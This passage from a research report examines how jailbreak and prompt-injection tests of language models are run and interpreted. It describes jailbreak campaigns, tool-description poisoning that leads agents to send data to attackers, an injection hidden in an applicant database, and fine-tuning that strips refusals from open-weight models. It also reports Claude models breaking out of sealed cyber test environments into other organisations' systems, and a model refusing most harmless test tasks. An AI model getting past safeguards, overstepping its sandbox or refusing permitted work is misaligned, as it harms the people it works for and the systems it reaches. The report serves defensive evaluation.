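| Attacks | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided, none adapted to the target | Developed by testers with feedback from the safeguards |
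| Effort | The same fixed set for each model | Often hours for a jailbreak |
| Domain | Cyber and four kinds of weapon | Jailbreaks reported in cyber |
| Threshold | Success on more than three quarters of 72 requests in a domain | No numerical threshold given |
| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

Access probably explains a good deal of the difference. UK AISI received the labels while it worked, and a tester who learns that a classifier flagged a message can change that message and try again, whereas an outsider sees only that the request failed. OpenAI had given UK AISI deeper access in earlier tests of its biosecurity safeguards, including versions of the model with some guardrails removed and the ability to switch off selected protections.

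Testing layers separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. Suppose three independent layers each let through 1% of attacks. A random attack then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. A tester who could try each layer alone would need about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all, to find something that passed each one, and would then have to combine the results. FAR.AI credits the success of the two stronger models in its test to several independent layers working together, an advantage that inside information reduces.

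The definition of "universal" also matters. FAR.AI sent separate requests, sometimes with prepared follow-up messages, and counted how many the model answered. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, instead defines a universal jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks* as one that lets someone carry out a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model. OpenAI similarly argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, so it worries much less about jailbreaks that work on only one task.

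An attack can meet one definition without meeting the other. If a jailbreak works on 80% of requests, and a task has 20 steps that each succeed independently at that rate, all 20 will succeed only about 1% of the time. The actual rate could be higher, since an attacker could retry failed steps and a model that has begun to cooperate may continue. Still, FAR.AI might count this attack as universal while a tester interested in long tasks might not. Conversely, a jailbreak that reliably gets an agent to complete an intrusion might do poorly on a set of 72 unrelated questions.

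Timing also complicates the comparison. FAR.AI's results cover the week after OpenAI published its card, and by then OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. FAR.AI might have found some of them if it had tested earlier, though this seems unlikely because the attacks were so different. OpenAI's account of the UK AISI tests also refers to "the system" without naming Sol, one of three GPT-5.6 models in the card.

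The two results are therefore consistent. FAR.AI's attacks were mostly adaptations of public techniques, and its result indicates that someone who recombines such techniques without learning from the target will probably fail. UK AISI's result shows that skilled testers with inside information could succeed quickly. The same contrast appeared with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found one that bypassed the model's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. Because the difference has appeared twice, it is harder to dismiss as an accident of timing. In the terms used above, FAR.AI's *d* seems to be low for weaknesses that only a well-informed adaptive tester can find.

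Neither result shows how long a skilled attacker without inside information would need. OpenAI stresses that real attackers would not have UK AISI's access. They should therefore take longer to find new jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak that someone found with privileged access may work for anyone who obtains the text. Attackers may also have months, whereas testers must finish before a launch.

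### A zero after a repair

OpenAI also ran its own search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. It used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best jailbreak it found, with the model making hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time in the first internal campaign and 0% of the time after OpenAI added further protections.

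OpenAI's zero is much weaker evidence than FAR.AI's, even though far more computing went into it. OpenAI had already seen the attack and adjusted the safeguards to stop it, so the result shows only that the repair worked on that attack, and OpenAI claims no more than that. A structural vulnerability is by definition one that survives the repair of a single instance. To learn whether the repair also stopped the rest of the class, OpenAI would need to run a new search against the repaired system and report what it found. OpenAI accepts in the card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says its aim is to make them take considerable time and effort to discover.

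### What a null result should state

A reader can judge a null result only by knowing how hard the tester tried and in what way. At a minimum, the tester should report:

- the attack distribution, meaning where the attacks came from, how the tester chose among them, and whether any adapted to the target;
- the budget, in attacks, attempts per attack, computing time and hours of expert work;
- the access, including any knowledge of the defences and any feedback from them;
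- the skill of the testers, preferably with their results on other systems under the same conditions;
- the stopping rule, including how many earlier runs took place and what happened in them.

The attack distribution comes first because the 3 ÷ *n* bound is meaningless without it. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* makes a related point with a case study of how one component of a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. The number of attempts also needs care, because a thousand spellings of one prompt are not a thousand independent draws and may provide little more evidence than a single attack would.

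The stopping rule is easier to overlook. Suppose that 0.3% of attacks work and a developer runs batches of 1,000 until one has no successes. Each batch has about a 5% chance of this, so the chance of at least one such batch in 20 is 64%. If the developer published only that batch, readers would calculate an upper bound of 0.3% without knowing that the other batches had contained dozens of successes. Repairing the system between batches is legitimate, but the tester should report the repairs and use new attacks afterward, since the old ones no longer provide an independent check.

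Stopping early can also mislead. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing time, but stability alone would be a poor reason to stop when no attack has succeeded. After 50 failures in a row, the estimated success rate has stayed at 0%, but the true rate could still be about 6%.

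The report should also name the exact version tested and the date. Rando and colleagues warn that companies often update their models without announcing it, and announced updates can change results too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for refusing harmful cyber requests drawn from real use rose from 0.981 in July to 0.999 in August, but its score on synthetic requests fell from 0.998 to 0.982. A null result from July may therefore understate how well the August model resists some requests and overstate it for others.

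Finally, the reader needs to know who or what judged the answers. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the same language model as the tester's judge and blocks every answer that the judge would call unsafe. No attack could then count as successful, even if the defence let through harmful answers that the judge failed to recognise. A partial overlap between a filter and a judge could cause a smaller error of the same kind, which readers could not detect from the published attack success rate.

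Reported this way, FAR.AI's result would be that none of 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public techniques, and none of 500 combinations guided by a specialist, scored as a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026. The attacks did not adapt to the target, and the same set had broken two other leading models. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the random combinations might still work. FAR.AI already publishes nearly all of this. OpenAI's account of UK AISI's tests omits the number of testers, attempts and jailbreaks, but a successful attack needs less explanation, because one working universal jailbreak shows that the weakness exists, however many attempts it took to find.

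## Whether a result for one model holds for another

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol covers a single version of the model during one week of July. Developers release new versions every few months, customers train open-weight models further, and companies connect the same model to different software. Testers can't repeat every test after every change, so they need to know how far a result applies beyond the model tested. If a weakness is structural, they should be able to learn something about related models from a result for one.

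The three views of testing differ on whether a result for one model should hold for another. People who assume the weakness expect it in every model of the same kind, so they take a successful attack on one model as evidence against all of them, but a good result for one model is no evidence in favour of another. People who test by attacking have usually credited the result to the developer's methods. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks test a single checkpoint, and the jailbreaks that break it are treated as a property of its training data and safety training. If that were right, a second model with the same training should break on the same prompts. People who look inside models expect an attack on one model to work on another when the two represent text in similar ways.

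*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides some evidence for this last prediction. It compared 20 open-weight models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, the researchers checked which other prompts each model represented most similarly. The more two models agreed on this, the better a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

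Whether an attack works on other models also depends on its form. Jailbreaks written as text often work on several models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tried attacks that feed optimised numbers straight into a model in place of words. These mostly failed on models other than the one they were made for, even when both models used internal vectors of the same size. Tests of a model's internals have a similar limit, since Guo and colleagues had to calibrate their detector to each model.

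There is also support for assuming that a weakness found in one model exists in others. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. Every model failed at least once in each of four categories, and attacks that broke the most secure models frequently broke other companies' models too. Some models are still harder to break than others, and the cost of doing so varied more than a hundredfold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

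These comparisons can't show what causes the differences, because the models differ in data, design and safety training all at once. Chang and colleagues varied one of these at a time.

### The same training, run again

A model's weights start with random values, and its training text arrives in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Chang and colleagues asked whether repeating the training with a new seed would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

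Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 "data recipes", each with its own sources and filtering. For every recipe, the collection includes three one-billion-weight models that differ only in the seed for pretraining, the first stage of training. They then gave all 75 models the same post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to refuse. They did this twice for each model, shuffling the examples differently each time, which produced 150 models.

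The researchers sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and collected more than nine million responses in total. They calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then measured the correlation between these rates for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

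Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, and this noise would lower the correlation even between identical models. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = *r* ÷ √(*ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂)

Here *r* is the measured correlation, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' results, each estimated from how well one half of that model's responses agreed with the other half.

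| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 97% |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 66% |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 | 61% |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation between prompts on one model that the other model's results account for. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order of the three figures was the same for all 25 recipes. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data, contrary to the usual assumption behind benchmarks.

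Using the same seed made models only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more, with identical starting weights and the text in the same order. The correlation between models from these runs averaged 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. Graphics chips don't perform training calculations in exactly the same way every time, and in a separate check, the weights of supposedly identical runs already differed after the first training step. A developer therefore can't recreate a tested model by repeating its training, and has to keep the weights for the test results to still apply.

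### Which attacks work and how often they work

The data recipe matters more for how often a model breaks. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe. But they show that two models can be about equally weak overall and still differ in which prompts break them.

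This affects anyone who tests one model to learn which attacks to worry about. Some of the prompts came from a set of 91 attack templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model 2.2% of the time if both models came from the same pretraining run, and 25.3% of the time if they came from different runs on the same data.

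Jailbreaks still carry over from one model to another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked 99.4% as often on a model from the same pretraining run, 93.1% as often on a model from a different run on the same data, and 91.9% as often on a model trained on different data. When many attacks work well, a modest change in their success rates can change which one works best while leaving all of them dangerous.

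Many models are therefore susceptible to this class of attack, though the ranking of particular prompts depends on the training run. The strongest templates tended to break all the models, as people who assume the weakness is shared would expect. But a tester who wants to know which attack is most dangerous for a given model has to test that model.

A billion weights is very small by current standards, so these figures may not hold for leading commercial models. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but that range is too narrow to support a prediction for models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the study with much larger models would take a lot of computing time. Another team's pretraining runs for models with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours each on an A100 chip.

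The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but a manual audit lowered that estimate to 27.8%. This error probably does not explain the main result, because human labels for four of the models also showed more agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

The figure of 0.984 is the easiest to misread, because the two rounds of post-training in this study used the same examples in a different order. A real safety update usually involves new examples or a new method, so it may change the model far more. For example, OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 raised one of Sol's refusal scores and lowered another.

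### The model and the software around it

Two agents can use the same checkpoint but different frameworks, the software that gives a model its list of tools and carries out its requests to use them. Many frameworks connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool comes with a description in ordinary language. The framework passes this description to the model, but users rarely see it. An attacker can therefore carry out prompt injection by publishing a tool whose description contains instructions to steal data.

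In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 12 setups to find out how much the framework matters. Eleven setups used a framework, and one connected directly to the model. With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations. In each test, the user asked for something harmless while both legitimate tools and a malicious one were available. The researchers planted a fake secret in the agent's files and ran a server that recorded any attempt to send data to the attacker.

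Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful once the agent issued a tool call that served the attacker. By that definition, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid tests, but the secret reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of those successes.

The model made the largest difference. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Most frameworks had similar averages, with three exceptions:

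| Framework | Success rate across all models | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completes the outgoing call that the attack requires |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocks 14 of the 45 scenarios |
| The other eight frameworks and the direct connection | 23.4 to 26.1% | They pass descriptions to the model unchecked |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as pieces of code |

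Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that all the resistance they observed came from the models, because no framework deliberately checks tool descriptions. They are right that no framework has an intentional defence, but an accidental one can also protect customers, and attacks on AG2 succeeded at about a fifth of the average rate. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four organisations, and all five were rejected, mostly on the grounds that someone else was responsible.

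Although the nine setups had nearly equal averages, the success rate for a single model varied across them by a median of 10.2 percentage points. It didn't vary at all for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, but it varied by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. A result for Llama 4 Maverick in one framework is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The tester can't know beforehand whether a new model's results will vary as little as DeepSeek-R1's or as much as Llama 4 Maverick's.

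Attack success rates can also differ widely between models from the same developer. Anthropic's three newest models in the study had rates below 2%, while its two older ones had 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 3.6%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had 44.0%. Independent tests by the security company Gray Swan found an even wider spread across models for prompt injection in general. Attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised the strongest model 2.3% of the time and the weakest 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

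The low success rates may not hold for new attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli used mostly published techniques and gave every model the same scenarios, so some of the resistance may be what Ye and colleagues call attack memorisation. Repeating the full test with the same models and software, however, gave the same verdict for 93.5% of the combinations, and the overall success rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

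### A weakness that every tested model shared

Results carry over best between models for attacks in which the owner of an open-weight model changes it to remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and others that appeared in August, tested nine such attacks on 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Most trained the model on harmful examples. One changed its internal activations instead, and two trained it only on harmless data, to see whether ordinary customisation would accidentally weaken the safeguards.

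The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They accepted only settings that reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. Without this limit, an attack that ruined the model could still seem successful. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers sought the most harmful answers without the limit.

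With the limit in place, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. Other researchers had trained five of them, all versions of the same Llama model, to resist tampering. The best of these, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its knowledge score before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original Llama model. Training on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less than the deliberate attacks did.

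The test covered models with 8 billion weights, which are far from the largest available, though University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* gives the impression that it covered the strongest open models. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which scored 0.86 to 0.93, so there was no sign that greater size gave protection.

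A separate test by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, supports the finding. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that models with their safeguards removed failed every time. One Llama model's safety score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 when its safeguards were removed.

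A count of 21 out of 21 is not conclusive on its own. Even if the 21 models were a random sample, up to 13% of open-weight models could still resist these attacks, by the arithmetic used earlier for null results. The sample was not random, because several of the models are closely related. A better reason to expect the same result in other open-weight models is that their owners can retrain them, whoever developed them.

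Even in this class, the details vary between models. The same attack was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models. Post-trained Qwen models resisted tampering slightly better than those that had only been pretrained, while the reverse was true for Llama models. A tester can expect some form of tampering to succeed on a new open-weight model, but can't be sure which form will work best.

### When to test again

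These findings support retesting whenever a change affects what produced the original result. How long a result holds therefore depends on which of the three questions about a weakness it answers. A finding that models of a certain kind have the weakness holds until someone changes the design that causes it. A result for a checkpoint holds as long as the weights stay the same, and a result for a deployment holds only as long as the software and tools around the model stay the same.

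| Change | Results that lapse | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining, even on the same data | Success rates, rankings of attacks, null results and the calibration of internal detectors | That models of this kind have the weakness |
| New post-training of the same pretrained model | Success rates and null results | That models of this kind have the weakness |
| Further training by a customer, even on harmless data | All results about refusals | That the owner can remove the refusals |
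| New tools or a new framework | Success rates for prompt injection, and any estimate of the harm an attacker could do | Jailbreak results for the model used without tools |
| A new filter that can only block messages | Successful attacks, until the tester has repeated them | Null results for the same attacks |
| Removal of a filter | Null results | Successful attacks |

If a company moves its email assistant to another framework but keeps the same checkpoint, it needs to repeat its prompt injection tests, because the new framework may present outside text differently or complete tool calls that the old one dropped. The company doesn't have to rerun a test of whether the model, in a plain chat, will explain how to make a weapon.

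Adding a filter that only blocks messages can't make a failed attack succeed, so earlier null results for the same attacks still apply. Attacks that succeeded before need retesting, and the filter needs testing against adaptive attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for tool descriptions, which rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. A company that installed this scanner and repeated only one of the 20 rejected attacks would think it had solved the problem, although the scanner would still miss 25 of the 45.

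When the weights have changed, the easiest first step is to repeat the attacks that worked before. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten also did so on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data 60.9% of the time. If prompts carried over independently, the chance of all five failing in a set of five such prompts would be less than 1% (0.391^5). But prompts with the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester should choose five with different templates. If any of them works, the weakness is still there. Otherwise, the tester needs to search for new attacks, as after any repair.

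Unannounced updates are harder to detect. Eight of the 18 model names in the tool poisoning study don't specify a dated version, so a customer who uses the same name later may get a different model. A tester can check for this by repeating a fixed set of prompts at intervals. In that study, 6.5% of the verdicts differed between two runs with nothing changed, so a much larger share would be a sign that the developer had changed something.

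Such a check can help identify the model. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from among 75 candidates 98% of the time, using its responses to 50 random jailbreak prompts. The models they matched had been post-trained separately, so a match would suggest that the developer had kept the same pretrained model. It would not rule out new post-training, which is enough to invalidate a null result.

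## What to do when the test cannot be run

Rules for retesting don't help an auditor who couldn't run the test in the first place. There are four common reasons for this, and they call for different remedies:

- The auditor lacks access to the model. The remedy is to obtain more access or to claim less.
- The test is too dangerous or too costly. The auditor can test a safer or cheaper substitute and explain how it differs from the real thing.
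- The model changes faster than anyone can test it. The auditor should say when each finding lapses, and concentrate on the parts of the system that change slowly.
- No valid test exists for the attack class. The developer should then assume that the model is susceptible and limit what an attack can reach.

Confusing the reasons a test cannot be run wastes effort. More access won't help if no valid test exists, and permanently restricting a model is a poor response when running the test would cost a few thousand dollars.

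### Too little access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send queries and read the answers. They also need white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor with black-box access can run only a finite number of queries, which can't guarantee anything about how the system will respond to other queries unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

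White-box access allows other kinds of evidence. For example, an auditor with only black-box access who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics can only collect examples. An auditor who can see the activations can also test whether a classifier can predict from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further to find out whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share.

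How much white-box access helps depends on the attack class. An auditor needs the training data to investigate data poisoning, and neither an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) nor the weights will provide it. The argument for white-box access is weaker for jailbreaks because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, people writing ordinary text are still among the most effective attackers of language models. Seeing which filter stopped a jailbreak, as UK AISI could when it tested GPT-5.6, may help the auditor more.

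*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because querying a system shows how it behaves and works on any model, whatever its internal design. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since an auditor who has the weights still needs to test the finished product. But ordinary black-box access can be too limited even for testing the product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a product's guardrails can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits may leave too few results for a statistically significant finding.

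Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can run the auditors' code on its own servers, so the weights never leave, or host the auditors in a secure room. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. A developer's own staff may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

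### What each level of access supports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the research institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Main access | Duration and rough cost | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
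| AAL-1 | API access to several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests over three weeks found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
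| AAL-3 | Full white-box access, all training data and continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

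The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

An auditor with only a customer's API account cannot reach even AAL-1, the lowest level, because customers can't usually compare unreleased versions or switch off the filters. Even with full white-box access, an auditor could not conclude that a model has no structural vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

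Some developers have begun to give evaluators deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

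The terms differ between assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff its assessors may interview. Transluce can use only the models and documents that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) An assessment with such limits can still be useful, but readers need to know about them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that evaluators must be free to explain what they couldn't check.

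### Tests that are too dangerous or too costly

Some tests can harm people outside the laboratory. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off, then got into other organisations' real systems.

A safer test keeps the attack but replaces whatever it could damage. Shaikh and Montaruli, for example, planted a fake secret and ran the attacker's server themselves. But a model may behave differently in an artificial setting. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and prompt injections. They suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks. A low attack success rate there might partly reflect the same caution, which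 the model might not show in a customer's mailbox.

Cost is the main obstacle to testing how easily someone could poison a leading model's training data, because a direct test would require training the model again on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 much smaller models instead. A developer that relies on their results should state that it is extrapolating to a larger model.

Even an AAL-1 audit would be far too expensive for a small firm that only wants to buy an email assistant. The firm can still list what the assistant can read and do, which costs almost nothing and shows the most harm an attack could cause.

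### Models that change too fast

If an audit takes weeks, the product may have changed by the time it is finished. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Testing only the version about to go on sale can also be too late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo is seeking to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

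Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when the conditions no longer hold. The retesting rules in the previous section could supply those conditions. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's decision procedures, at long intervals. They would review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

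Agents make this harder because they can choose their tools while they work. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an agent may search for a suitable service and connect to it in the middle of a task. Nobody can test that combination beforehand because it doesn't exist until the agent creates it. But a developer can limit the agent to a fixed list of services, and the auditor can then test the code that enforces the list. That code may stay the same through many versions of the model.

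### Assuming that the model is susceptible

More access, money and time do not always make a test possible. No efficient test can find certain backdoors, and no test so far can show that a language model will resist every prompt injection. In these cases, the sensible default is to treat the model as susceptible and ask what a successful attack could do. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend managing such weaknesses with architectural safeguards, operational limits and monitoring, but accept that these may not remove all the risk.

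*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) turns this default into a rule for designers. Once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow the rule to varying degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
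| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content that those actions carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
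| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the query before the deletion |

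Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under "plan then execute", the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, because the assistant settled the plan before reading the entry. But the entry can still change the body of the email.

These protections make agents less flexible. An action selector can do only what its designers thought of, and a fixed plan works badly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose building agents for narrower jobs.

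### CaMeL and its cost in usefulness

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working example of "code then execute". A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a Python program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid the agent to email private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. CaMeL recovers some of the separation between instructions and data that a parameterised query gives a database, and enforces it in ordinary code outside the model.

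Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the drop could be larger in a deployment that uses such policies.

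Other researchers measured a greater loss on the original AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the defence that the paper proposes. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, scored 31.0% for usefulness, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for the paper's own method. Both papers promote rival defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, so these results may understate what a well-configured CaMeL can do. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also uses more computing power, with the median task needing 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

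Much of the lost usefulness comes from having to write the program before seeing the data. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL was secure but didn't finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the program made at most two tool calls and then stopped, often returning raw output such as a list of emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model can't look at a result and adjust.

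CaMeL also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, using any tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the rerun but became much less useful.

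Another gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which CaMeL protected each agent but nothing protected the link between them. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the attacker as well as sending it to Julie.

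Such failures were rare in their larger test, where using CaMeL on each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced it to zero, but lowered usefulness on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler check that a developer can make without redesigning the agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

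- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should not work unsupervised if it needs to read untrusted input, access private data and send messages. Meta's example is an email assistant, which by default does all three. Its designers could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

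Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures, since a user may approve a bad message without reading it and an injection can still put false information into a summary. The exception for trusted recipients is also questionable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker might have the assistant write to the user's coworker and ask them to approve a security-sensitive action. The coworker may be a trusted recipient, and would have good reason to believe the message.

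### Records of where training data came from

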